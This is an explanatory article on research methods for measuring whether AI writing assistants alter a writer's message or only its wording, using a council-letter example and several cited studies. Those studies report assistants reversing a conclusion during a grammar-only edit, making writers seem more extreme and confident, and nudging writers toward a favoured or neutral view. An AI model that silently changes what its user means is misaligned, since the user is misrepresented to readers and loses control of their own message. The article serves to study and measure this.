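# Measuring whether an AI writing assistant changed a writer's message or only the wording

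## What an assistant can change: wording, message or intention

An AI writing assistant is a program that writes or alters text for a person who then sends it under their own name. Most run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it. Some are built into email clients and word processors, and people also use general chatbots this way. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about a million messages and found that writing made up 40% of work-related use in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked the chatbot to alter text they supplied.

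A text written with an AI assistant usually differs from what the writer would have written alone. Often the assistant has only polished the wording. But the text may also commit the writer to something they never meant, or the writer may have changed what they meant to say while writing. A reader comparing the two texts can see that they differ but has to work out why.

### Where the help arrives

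In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writing as planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing the result, and said that writers move back and forth between the three. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) starts from their account, and *TreeWriter* (2026) sorts existing assistants by much the same stages. The stage matters for measurement because a writer who is still planning has more left to decide.

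Inline completion can interrupt a writer's planning. When the writer pauses, a proposed continuation appears at the cursor a second or two later, to accept, edit or ignore. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used such a tool to write an opinion piece about social media, and replayed each session to its writer during the interview. One recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers had stopped asking themselves what they thought and had begun asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side of the question, and it interrupted often, so milder tools may have less of this effect. A completion can save typing for a writer who already knows where the sentence is going, but supply the idea for one who doesn't.

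An assistant can change a writer's message even when it is given a finished draft and asked only to correct the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed, with instructions that ranged from general revision to grammar correction alone. One student had concluded that the perks of the cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. In the version edited for grammar, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the comparison, removed "perhaps" and left a conclusion that no longer follows from the reason given for it. This is one example, which the researchers picked to make their point, so it shows only that such a change can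 happen.

Drafting from notes leaves the assistant the most room, because it has to fill in whatever the notes leave open. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, compared this directly with rewriting. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinion on political propositions in three forms: a rating from 0 to 100, a few bullet points, and a full paragraph. A model then wrote a new paragraph from just one of these, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Other people rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI had any part in them. Averaged over 20 qualities, each on a 100-point scale, the assisted paragraphs differed from the writers' own by:

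- 10.5 points when the model had only the rating
- 10.2 points when it had the bullet points
- 6.0 points when it had the full paragraph and an instruction to improve it
- 4.8 points when it had the full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it.

The 20 qualities include clarity and friendliness as well as political stance, so these figures mix changes of tone with changes of substance. Somewhat surprisingly, readers' impressions shifted almost as far when the model was given bullet points listing the writer's reasons as when it was given only a number.

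Some assistants add no text. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes designs in which the software coaches the writer through a task or offers a range of ideas to explore. This help may leave no text to compare, even though it comes while the writer is still deciding what to say.

### Four terms

*Wording* is a text's words, grammar, order and tone. *Message* is what the text commits its writer to: the position, the claims and reasons, and how firmly the writer holds each of them. Firmness belongs to the message because, as the philosopher C. S. Peirce stressed, a proposition is distinct from what a person does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes his list of ways a person can treat the same proposition, which include affirming it, doubting it and putting it as a question. Someone who writes that a road closure will ruin the bakery commits to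 more than someone who wonders whether it might.

The line between wording and message is not always clear. Gottlob Frege pointed out that replacing "and" with "but" does not change whether a sentence is true, though it does suggest a contrast. Comparing drafts therefore requires rules for classifying such edits.

*Stated intention* is what the writer reports wanting to say, and it is always identified as reported before or after writing. *Attitude* is the writer's own view of the issue, as they would give it in a survey. The two usually agree but can differ. The secretary of a residents' association may privately welcome a road closure and still intend to write against it because the members voted that way. Researchers also can't infer a writer's attitude from an essay alone. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an experiment with 1,506 people, found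 that participants' essays differed according to the assistant they had used. This difference might or might not have reflected a real change of opinion, so the researchers also examined a separate survey that participants answered after writing.

### A letter to the council

In a hypothetical case, a council plans to close a street to traffic and invites comments. A resident who depends on deliveries types, "I oppose the closure unless deliveries are still allowed." She asks an assistant to help her turn this into a proper letter, and the letter she sends reads, "I support the closure, with provision for deliveries."

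Both sentences mention the closure and the deliveries, and if the council exempts delivery vans, they have much the same result. But if the council finds an exemption impractical, her note is an objection, while her letter still supports the closure, with an unmet request. A clerk sorting the replies would count the note as "against" and the letter as "for".

Four different things could happen between a note like hers and the finished letter.

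**Only the wording changed.** This would be true if the letter had said, for example, "I must object to the proposed closure unless the scheme preserves access for deliveries." That sentence is stiffer than her note and sounds less like her, but it commits her to the same thing. Loss of personal style can be measured separately. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports that AI rewriting substantially weakened the signals software uses to tell writers of personal messages apart. That finding is about who seems to be writing, which can change while most of the message stays the same.

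**The message changed and she has not noticed.** She still opposes the closure unless deliveries can continue. She skimmed the letter, saw the right topics in a pleasant tone, and sent it.

People miss larger changes than hers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements before the participants read out their answers and explained them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just marked. They caught reversals more often when they had marked a stronger opinion, but they still accepted about a third of the reversals where they had chosen the very end of the scale. Answering a rigged survey is quite different from reviewing a letter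 about one's own street, but the study does show that reading a text over and approving it is weak evidence that it matches what one meant.

Writers using real assistants also often approve the text they are given. In the British experiment, they left the AI paragraph unchanged 77% of the time. Yet readers rated the writers as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8) than they seemed from their own paragraphs, and most writers said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. It is less clear whether they failed to notice the change. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues added warnings about such effects, and people edited no more than before. The researchers take this as evidence that writers are not simply unaware of the change and may accept it because the text reads well. But a general warning does not identify which sentence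 changed, so a writer could believe it and still miss the sentence. In either case, the letter differs from what the resident intended, and only she can say whether she knew.

**The writer changed her mind, and the letter reflects her new view.** While working with the assistant, she read a passage about children walking to school, and it persuaded her. The letter accurately says what she now means. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described a similar experience, recalling that a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more".

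**She had no settled view and formed one while writing.** Her note was a first attempt. When she typed it, she was annoyed about the deliveries but had not decided about the closure. *Ai.llude* (2024) observes that writing changes a writer's goals along with the text, so this happens without any software.

| Case | What she means before writing | What the letter commits her to | What she means afterwards |
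|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording changed | Oppose unless deliveries continue | Oppose unless deliveries continue | Oppose unless deliveries continue |
| Unnoticed change | Oppose unless deliveries continue | Support, with deliveries | Oppose unless deliveries continue |
| Changed intention | Oppose unless deliveries continue | Support, with deliveries | Support, with deliveries |
| View formed while writing | Nothing settled | Support, with deliveries | Support, with deliveries |

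### Telling the cases apart

The council clerk has only the middle column of the table, where the last three rows are identical, so even close reading cannot distinguish those cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the resident had in mind at two different times.

To tell an unnoticed change from a changed intention, someone has to ask the writer, after she has written the letter, what she wants the council to do. If she still opposes the closure, there is an *expression gap*, meaning that readers take the letter to say something she does not mean. The letter should be out of sight when she is asked, because the clipboard experiment suggests that she might otherwise defend whatever is on the page. People can also defend a position for a minute without adopting it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried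 a similar trick with political statements in Argentina. Voting intentions did not change, although earlier work in Sweden had found that they did. Participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

Asking her afterwards cannot distinguish a changed intention from a view she formed while writing, because in both cases she now supports the closure and the letter agrees with her. Telling them apart requires a record of her view from before she opened the assistant, and that record must allow the answer "I haven't decided". The *intention shift* is the distance between her stated intentions before and after, so it can be measured only if she had a position to begin with. Her note is a poor substitute for this record, because a firm opinion and a tentative one can look exactly alike in a note.

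Checking either the writer's position before she starts the letter or her own account of it afterwards will distinguish a change she didn't notice from a view she formed while writing. If she missed a change, she had a position beforehand, and her later account contradicts the letter. A writer who formed her view while writing had no position beforehand, and her later account matches the letter.

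Published results run into the same difficulty. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Among those who let it write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people writing alone. The researchers infer that these essays don't convey what their writers thought, which would mean the writers didn't notice the changes, or at least tolerated them. That may be right, but the number of neutral essays would be the same if the chatbot had persuaded people to take a neutral view, or if they had started without an opinion on a rather vague question and adopted the chatbot's. Participants also chose how much to rely on the chatbot, and perhaps those with the least to say relied on it most.

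Only a changed intention or a newly formed view bears on whether an assistant shapes what people want to say. An unnoticed change to the message can still do harm, since the resident's letter lands in the wrong pile, but her goals have not changed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using a plan to clear a forest. One person values the forest and sends an AI-drafted public comment that misses their position. Another, under unconscious pressure in a conversation with an AI, comes to rank economic needs above the forest. Among 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, the researchers found some users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages and said things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers could mostly rate only the potential for harm, because a transcript often does not show what the user valued or did afterwards.

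Even a clear shift in intention does not show that the assistant caused it, since people also change their minds when they write alone. The measurements therefore begin with a record of what the writer means to say, made before the assistant gives any help. An unassisted draft then provides an estimate of what the writer would have produced alone. This draft and the assisted text can be compared for changes of meaning and given to blind readers, who judge what the writer believes without knowing which text had help. The next sources of evidence are the suggestion log, a time-stamped record of what appeared on the screen and what the writer did with it, and follow-up questions to the writer. It is worth combining the results to ask whether a changed message is evidence of a changed goal only once all of these are available.

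## Recording what the writer means to say before help arrives

What the resident means to say has to be recorded before she opens the assistant, because she may not be able to reconstruct it afterwards. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, describe a survey experiment with 965 students in which many of those who answered a question differently the second time reported that their opinion had not changed. They add that some of the students may not have been paying attention.

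The question should be about what the writer intends the letter to say. The secretary writing on behalf of the residents' association would answer "What do you want your letter to tell the council?" differently from "Do you support the closure?", because the second question is about her own attitude.

The resident also has to answer before she uses AI at all, even to organize her thoughts. A participant in *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026), a study of people working out opinions with several AI personas, described talking with the AI until "it had produced a viewpoint I thought I could adopt", which he then pasted into his draft. A researcher who waited until the participant began drafting to ask what he meant to say would have recorded the AI's viewpoint as his starting point.

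### Ways to ask

| Form | What the resident might give | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 (oppose) to 100 (support) | 30 | The condition about deliveries, and all her reasons |
| One-sentence summary | "I oppose the closure unless deliveries are still allowed." | Her reasons |
| List of reasons | "My shopping comes by van. There is nowhere else to unload." | Where the reasons lead her overall |
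| Outline | Objection, then deliveries, then a proposed exemption | How firmly she holds each part |
| Thinking aloud | "I'm cross about this, but is it the closure or the vans?" | Thoughts too quick or too vague to speak |

A rating makes the shift easy to calculate. If the writer gives 30 before writing and 70 afterwards, her intention shift is 40 points, and readers can place the finished letter on the same scale. But 30 could mean mild opposition, or firm opposition that one concession would remove. A written sentence preserves that condition, though someone then has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Collecting both takes about a minute, and each makes up for the other's main weakness.

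The amount of detail to require depends on the study's purpose. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), an experiment on editing AI drafts for personal style, required at least 30 characters of planned details for each task, such as where the couple met for a set of wedding vows. A model then used these details to write the draft. This suited a study of style because participants would not have to spend their edits correcting facts. But 30 characters would be too few to record a position. The resident could type "I oppose the closure unless deliveries" and pass the minimum without stating the full condition.

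At the other extreme, participants in the writing experiment of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) wrote a complete email alone, then asked an AI for feedback and revised through at least two rounds. A complete draft records reasons, ordering and degrees of firmness that no questionnaire would ask about. This method also requires everyone to write a draft before using the assistant, which the resident does not do.

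Thinking aloud records a writer's intention as it develops. However, Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, object that talking intrudes on the writing and may disrupt it or make it more deliberate. An older alternative is to sound a tone at intervals and have writers classify what they are doing at that moment. Bhat and colleagues used session replays, which avoid interruptions but come too late to record what the writer meant before the help arrived. Thinking aloud is probably best kept for small studies that look for possible explanations, and not used with participants whose shift a researcher wants to measure.

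### Certainty and importance

A writer who gives a rating of 50 might be torn between two strong arguments, might not care, or might have first heard of the closure a minute ago. Only the first has a balanced view that the assistant could change. A separate rating of certainty and an option to answer "I haven't decided" both help to distinguish these cases.

Recording how certain the writer is of a claim also lets a researcher compare that certainty with how firmly the finished text states the claim. If the resident was 40% sure that the closure would stop her deliveries, and the letter states it as a fact, the message has changed even though the claim is the same.

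Röttger and colleagues recorded their writers' opinions before any AI drafting. They also asked the writers to rate their knowledge, the topic's importance and their confidence from 0 to 100, and the medians were 56, 65 and 74. They took this as a sign that assigning topics at random had not generally forced people to write about topics they knew or cared nothing about. The medians can't rule that out for the writers with the lowest ratings, who are the most likely to form a view while writing.

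Recording how important each point is to the writer is most useful when the message lists reasons. An assistant that drops the resident's complaint about the new signposts changes her message less than one that drops her point about deliveries, even though each omits one reason. If she rates the importance of each reason from 1 to 5 beforehand, evaluators don't have to guess which omissions matter most to her.

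### How ideas change without an assistant

The best evidence on what happens to a recorded intention comes from an experiment that involved no AI at all. Baaijen, Galbraith and De Glopper (2010), in *Writing*, had 84 students at the University of Groningen write an article for the university newspaper on whether growing dependence on computers and the internet was a good thing. The procedure had four steps:

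1. The students spent 10 minutes listing every relevant idea they could think of, in no more than a sentence each. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they knew about the topic.
2. They spent 5 minutes planning. Half of them, chosen at random, wrote one sentence summing up their opinion, and the other half wrote a structured outline.
3. They wrote for 30 minutes, arguing for their own view, while software logged their keystrokes.
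4. They rated their knowledge again and spent another 10 minutes listing ideas. Then they compared the two lists and scored each later idea from 1 (identical to an earlier one) to 6 (no correspondence).

The researchers counted a later idea as preserved if it scored 1 to 3 and as new if it scored 4 to 6. This leaves the matching to the person who knows best what each idea meant, but people often don't notice when an idea has changed.

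Baaijen's (2012) doctoral thesis on the same students, *The development of understanding through writing*, reports that the second lists contained an average of 6.2 new ideas, of which coders found only 3.5 in the articles. The coders counted only fairly explicit statements, so they may have missed some ideas, but others may have occurred to the students after they had finished writing. A list made after writing is therefore an unreliable guide to what the text says, and researchers need to examine both the list and the text.

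The students' ratings of how much they knew changed less. The average rose from 4.66 to 5.00 among those who had planned with a single sentence. Among those who had made an outline, it rose from 4.55 to 4.62, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no change. Of 80 students, 51 gave the same rating both times, 23 gave a higher one the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

Within the one-sentence group, the students who felt they had learned something listed fewer new ideas. Those whose rating rose listed 4.9 on average, and those whose rating stayed the same listed 7.8. Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Baaijen and colleagues suggest that writers retrieve some new ideas from memory because the article needs them, and form others while composing a sentence. In their account, only the ideas formed while composing add to writers' understanding, because writers already knew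 the rest. The explanation is plausible, although the researchers devised part of it to account for a result they had not predicted. Even if it is wrong, counting a writer's new ideas does not measure whether the writer's mind changed.

The researchers selected half the students for a strong tendency to adapt what they say to their audience, and half for a weak one. The total number of new ideas showed no effect of this trait or of the type of plan. Differences appeared when Baaijen separated major ideas, which the students had rated 4 or 5 for importance, from minor ones. Students with the strong tendency produced more major new ideas after a one-sentence plan than after an outline.

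After making a one-sentence plan, students who wrote straight through kept fewer of their major original ideas than those who went back and reworked earlier passages. Baaijen calls this drift, and points out that it need not reflect a change in what the writer thinks. Someone who compared a stated intention with the finished text could easily mistake drift for a change of mind.

None of these measures records a student's position, which can stay the same or reverse whether or not the student feels better informed. In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) describe a participant writing on the same question who formed her position as she wrote. She had set out the good and bad effects of the internet and needed a conclusion. She summarised both sides again, asked whether all internet use should be banned, and answered no. Then she remembered an alcohol industry slogan about drinking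 in moderation and tried the idea out on online forms and games. She arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation", pasted this in as her title, and deleted the paragraphs that had led her there.

If she had been using an assistant, we would naturally have suspected that the moderate conclusion came from it, because chatbots tend to write moderate conclusions.

### What the keystrokes add

Her deleted paragraphs would survive only in a keystroke log. Baaijen and colleagues summarised such logs with a simple ratio, the *text modification index*:

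text modification index = words typed during writing ÷ words in the final text

A student who typed 390 words to produce an article of 300 would score 1.3, and one who kept every word would score 1. In the one-sentence group, students whose knowledge rating rose had higher scores than those whose rating stayed the same. This fits the idea that they were working out what they thought by writing and revising sentences.

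The index can be extreme even when the content changes little. One student got such a score by deleting large sections and retyping them in very similar words, and Baaijen left this student out of the analysis of writing processes. With an AI assistant, the index needs to count inserted words as well as typed ones. Otherwise, a writer who types 100 words and accepts 200 from the assistant gets a score of 0.33 for a 300-word text. Even with this change, a high score might only mean that the writer accepted and then deleted many suggestions.

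Baaijen and Galbraith later analysed the Groningen logs in more detail. They measured how much each student wrote the article in order rather than going back to restructure it. They also distinguished sentences that students wrote in a clean run after a long pause from sentences that they began after a short pause and revised along the way.

Felt understanding rose more among students who restructured, though the correlation was weak (0.24). The second way of producing sentences, which the researchers call spontaneous, was associated with larger gains after a one-sentence plan but with losses after an outline. The researchers think that after an outline, writers mainly put ideas they have already chosen into words, which does not develop their understanding. That would explain an absence of gains, but not losses.

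Two writing tutors also scored the articles for quality, and the scores had no reliable overall relationship with gains in understanding. So when an assisted text reads well, that doesn't show whether the writer has thought anything through.

These findings come from 78 students writing on one topic, with one self-rating before writing and one after. Students weren't randomly assigned to pause or revise, so the keystroke results are correlations, and keystroke logs don't record what someone was thinking during a pause. The basic lesson depends only on a simpler observation, that within half an hour people writing alone end up with ideas they hadn't listed beforehand and lose some they had. A difference between before and after therefore can't be attributed to an assistant without comparing it with the change in a similar group that wrote without one.

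Suppose residents who use an assistant move 12 points towards supporting the closure, on average, and residents who write alone move 9. The best estimate of the assistant's effect is 3 points. Without the group writing alone, the estimate would have been 12. Researchers should also look at individual shifts, because if half the people move up by 10 and half move down by 10, the average shift is zero.

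### When asking changes the answer

An unassisted group does not solve every problem, because the act of recording an intention may alter it. The resident who has just written "I oppose the closure" may hold on to that position when a good argument against it appears on her screen. The study would then understate what the assistant does to people who open it without being questioned first. Participants in *From Intention to Text* (2026), who set writing goals with the help of an AI tool, said that clarifying their goals helped them keep to their intended direction. That is good for a writer and awkward for someone trying to measure how easily writers change direction. (Several also kept adjusting their plans as they wrote, so stating a goal does not make it permanent.)

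Asking writers what they intend to say may also create an intention they didn't have. If the resident is merely annoyed but the form requires a number, she might enter 30. A later answer of 70 would then look like a 40-point shift, even though she had no definite position at the start.

The Groningen experiment shows that the form of the request can matter. The two groups differed only in what they did for five minutes before writing, and the students who wrote one sentence reported a greater increase in knowledge than those who wrote an outline. An outline is a risky way to record an intention, since making one may suppress the development that the researcher hopes to observe. The experiment can't show the effect of asking at all, because every student had already spent ten minutes listing ideas.

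Those ten minutes would matter more if the writers were about to use an assistant. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people generate ideas for a writing task, with a language model available either from the start or only after they had thought independently. People who had the model from the start produced fewer original ideas. A study that makes everyone list their reasons first in effect puts everyone in the group that thought independently first.

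Survey researchers have studied much more thoroughly how asking a question before a treatment affects the results. They worry that asking the same question before and after may direct attention to certain considerations, make people want to appear consistent, or lead them to guess what the study is about and adjust their answers. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies and found that asking beforehand gave much the same results as not asking, with more precision. Jordan and colleagues then repeated six published experiments with 13,163 American adults and found that asking first consistently shrank the measured effects, but only slightly.

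They still recommend asking first in most cases, because it greatly reduces the number of people a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a study that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people. One that asks both before and after needs between 200 and 600, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

The replicated experiments are reassuring for a study that takes a quick rating, but less so for one that collects reasons or a draft. Their treatments were short pieces of information or changes of wording, and participants answered in seconds. Someone who has spent ten minutes writing out an argument is probably more committed to it than someone who has clicked on a scale is to their rating.

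### Including a group that nobody asks

The most direct remedy is to leave some people unasked and see whether it makes a difference. The *Solomon four-group design* does this by assigning writers at random to every combination of being asked or not and having the assistant or not. Everyone answers the question after writing. With invented figures for average support for the closure, and an assistant that favours it, the results might be:

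| | With the assistant | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before writing | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Not asked before writing | 58 | 48 | 10 |

The assistant appears to add 6 points of support among people who stated an intention first and 10 points among people who did not. The 4-point gap estimates how much asking weakened the assistant's effect. In the "without" column, asking alone lowers support by 2 points. A study with only the top row would have reported the 6-point effect but could not have shown that the effect is larger for people who are not asked before they write, as most users are not.

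The weakness of the design is that the gap is hard to estimate, because it is a difference between two differences and includes the random error of all four averages. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 100 people, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each row's difference and 5 points for the gap. A gap of 4 points would then be indistinguishable from zero. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,200 people in each group. A small study of this kind that reports "no significant effect" of asking may therefore well have missed a real effect.

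If the gap seems negligible, the two rows are separate estimates of the same thing and a researcher can pool them. *Solomon's four group design*, a statistical guide from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, describes a way to do this. The researcher analyses the asked groups, adjusting for their earlier answers, and simply compares the averages of the unasked groups. If neither result is conclusive, the researcher combines them by Stouffer's method, which in its basic form converts each result to a z-score, adds the two and divides by the square root of 2. Scores of 1.5 and 1.4 are both below the usual threshold of 1.96, but combined they give 2.05, which is above it.

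If the gap between the asked and unasked rows is large, pooling them would hide it. The unasked row is then the better guide to ordinary use, and the asked row shows what happens when people write down their view first. Unasked writers gave no earlier answer, so changes in an individual's intention can be measured only in the asked groups.

A simpler remedy is to ask days or weeks earlier, so that people have time to forget their answer. In at least one experiment with an AI writing assistant, participants took the baseline survey weeks before they wrote. Opinions can change in the meantime for unrelated reasons. An unassisted group surveyed at the same time can be used to estimate the average size of that change, but not its size for any one person. Some people will also drop out before the writing session. And a view recorded a month ago is closer to a general attitude than to what the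 resident means to say in this letter, because the resident could not have intended to say it before the council announced its plan.

It is unclear how much the delay helps. Jordan and colleagues varied how far apart the two questions were in their surveys and judged the design suitable even when the questions had to be close together. But that result concerns quick answers, and a list of reasons is easier to remember than a number.

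Distractor questions are even easier to add. If the resident also rates her views on library hours, bin collections and a new playground, the closure stands out less, and she is less likely to guess which answer the researcher will compare with her letter. Distractor questions don't help if she had no opinion until she was asked for one. The "I haven't decided" box is useful in that case, provided she sees it before she chooses a rating.

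## Finding out what the writer would have written alone

Suppose the resident recorded beforehand that she opposes the closure unless deliveries continue, but her finished letter supports the closure. The assistant may have caused the change, but people writing alone also depart from their plans, as the Groningen students did, and she might have softened the letter herself to avoid sounding rude. Judging the assistant's effect requires knowing what she would have written that afternoon without it.

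That letter doesn't exist, and she can't supply it. If she writes one now, she has already read the assisted version. If she had written one first, she would have opened the assistant with a finished letter in her head. Nobody can write the same text for the first time twice, so researchers have to estimate the unassisted draft from other people's writing, or from the same person's writing on another occasion. For estimating an assistant's average effect, the usual options run from worst to best:

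| Comparison text | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by people who chose to write alone | People who choose help would otherwise write much as these people do | There is usually a reason why some people choose help |
| The writer's own earlier draft | Writing alone first doesn't change what the assistant does to her | It probably does |
| Texts by people whom chance assigned to write alone | The groups are large enough to be alike on average | It gives an average, and not her letter |

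### Different people, same subject

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes researchers' reviews of each submitted paper. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews for the 2026 conference through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Abdulhai and colleagues then took about 9,000 papers that had one review labelled entirely human and one labelled entirely AI-generated, and compared the two reviews.

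The AI-labelled reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the human ones 4.13. The paper's abstract describes this as a full point, but the difference is 0.3. Human reviewers complained about unclear writing more than twice as often, while the AI-labelled reviews more often discussed whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. The AI-labelled reviews were 136% more likely to praise reproducibility, but such praise made up only 1.46% of their available labels (three strengths per review), compared with 0.62% for the human reviews.

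Comparing reviews of the same paper was sensible, because the result of an unpaired comparison would have depended on which papers the AI reviews covered. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), AI reviews scored fully human-written papers about a point higher than fully AI-generated papers.

But the pairing doesn't control for differences between the reviewers. Someone who uses a chatbot for a review may be busier or know less about the subject than a colleague who doesn't, and might have written a vaguer and kinder review even without it. It is also unclear whether these reviewers were breaking a rule, which matters because people who break a rule probably differ from people who use a permitted tool. Abdulhai and colleagues describe AI use as forbidden, but ICLR stated that reviewers could use it if they disclosed this and took responsibility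 for the result.

A large sample doesn't remove a consistent difference between the people who use AI and the people who don't. It does average out disagreement between reviewers of the same paper, which is considerable. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two readings of one paper at the 2026 conference had a correlation of only 0.20, where 1 would mean identical judgements. Over 9,000 pairs, a gap of 0.3 is too large to be chance, but it could still come from a difference between the two groups.

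Plagiarism Today also reports that scores rose with the amount of AI text in a review. This doesn't help much either, because we would see the same pattern whether AI raised the scores or more lenient reviewers relied on AI more.

Another reason to doubt that the AI set the scores comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents reviewed 60 papers from the same conference with no human involved. The agents' average scores were 7.3 with a GPT model and 6.1 with Claude, against 4.3 from human reviewers. If reviewers had been copying the AI's scores, their average should have been closer to the agents' averages than 4.43 is. They may have used different models or stricter instructions. But perhaps many of them chose the score themselves and asked the AI only to write the justification. A detector that examines the text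 can't distinguish such a review from one the AI wrote from scratch.

### Assigning help at random

If a coin flip determines which residents get the assistant, busy people and undecided people should be about equally common in both groups. What the residents without it write then shows, on average, what the others would have written alone.

In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about money and happiness for $8 each. They were not allowed to use the internet. Forty-five wrote alone and were warned that they would lose their payment if they used AI. The other 55 had a chatbot beside the essay and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

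Many of the 55 people who had access to the chatbot barely used it. Before analysing the results, the researchers therefore divided them into heavy users, who relied on the chatbot to produce the essay, and lighter users, who consulted it for information or advice or ignored it. They based this on the chat transcripts, the essays and people's own estimates of how much the chatbot had written. The statistical tests comparing heavy users with people writing alone have 69 degrees of freedom, which implies 71 people. If that includes all 45 who wrote alone, there were 26 heavy users and 29 lighter ones.

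A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The 68.9% rise in neutral essays among heavy users is a relative increase, and a rise from 10% to 17% would also be an increase of about 70%. If the test compared the two shares directly, the reported result (t = 2.44) suggests that the share rose from roughly 42% to 71%.

Compared with people writing alone, heavy users also rated their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative. They were about as satisfied with the result and reported about as much struggle in writing it. Lighter users gave ratings similar to those of people writing alone.

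These ratings don't show whether the heavy users agreed with their essays, because a person can accept every claim in an essay that doesn't sound like them. An open question at the end, about how well the essay reflected the writer's views, comes closer to measuring this. But the questionnaire before writing covered only attitudes to AI and writing habits, not views on money and happiness, so intention shift can't be calculated for any participant.

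### People who chose to rely on the chatbot

The trial assigned the chatbot at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so comparing heavy users with everyone who wrote alone is not a randomised comparison. The researchers defined the groups before looking at the results, which stopped them from choosing the cutoff that gave the most striking answer. However, this could not make the people above and below the cutoff alike.

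The numbers below show how much this could matter. They combine the approximate shares and group sizes worked out above with two invented possibilities for the lighter users.

| | Writers | Neutral essays if heavy use caused the whole gap | Neutral essays if the chatbot changed nobody's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote alone | 45 | 42% | 42% |
| Heavy users | 26 | 71% | 71% |
| Lighter users | 29 | 42% | 16% |
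| Everyone offered the chatbot | 55 | 56% | 42% |

In the last column, the chatbot has no effect on anyone's position, and people who would have stayed neutral anyway were more likely to let it write. The heavy users are still 29 percentage points more neutral than the people who wrote alone. Only the bottom row distinguishes the two cases, so it is the row to look for when judging a study like this.

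The truth is probably somewhere between the two. When the researchers mapped the essays by overall content, the lighter users' essays were spread out much like those of people writing alone. A group in which only 16% stayed neutral would be unusually opinionated, and this might show up on the map. But the map could easily miss it, since two essays can discuss the same things and reach opposite conclusions.

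Even if heavy use caused the whole gap, counting everyone who was offered the chatbot roughly halves it. An effect of 29 points on 26 people out of 55 is an average effect of 14 points:

29 × 26 ÷ 55 ≈ 14

Statisticians call this second figure an *intention-to-treat* estimate because it counts people in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did there. A council could use it when deciding whether to put a chatbot on its consultation page, where some residents would ignore it. The 29 points would instead describe what happens to the essays of people who rely heavily on a chatbot. That is closer to what the resident wants to know about her own letter, but those people were not selected at random.

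Dividing 14 by the proportion of heavy users (26 ÷ 55, or 0.47) gives roughly the original 29, without any comparison of self-selected groups. This works only if being offered a chatbot did not affect the lighter users, and the sample essays in the paper's appendix make that hard to believe. One lighter user asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness and built an essay out of the reasons it listed. Another pasted in a draft that said money "is not needed for happiness" and asked for advice, and the finished essay said it "is not strictly necessary".

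The intention-to-treat figure is safer, but measuring it takes many people. With 45 people in one group and 55 in the other, a difference of 14 points has a standard error of about 10, so it would be indistinguishable from zero. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 200 people in each group. An earlier version of the paper, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reported 50 users. The trial has since doubled to 100 people, but it would need about 400.

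Trials on that scale are feasible. Baumann and colleagues describe one at ICLR 2025 that covered more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews. If the comments had no effect on the others, the average effect on everyone who received them would be about a quarter of the effect on those who made changes.

A smaller study could assign both whether writers get help and what kind they get. One group would start from a draft written by the chatbot, another could ask it only for information, and a third would write alone. The heavy users would then be chosen at random. The drawback is that some people would have to work in a way they never would at home.

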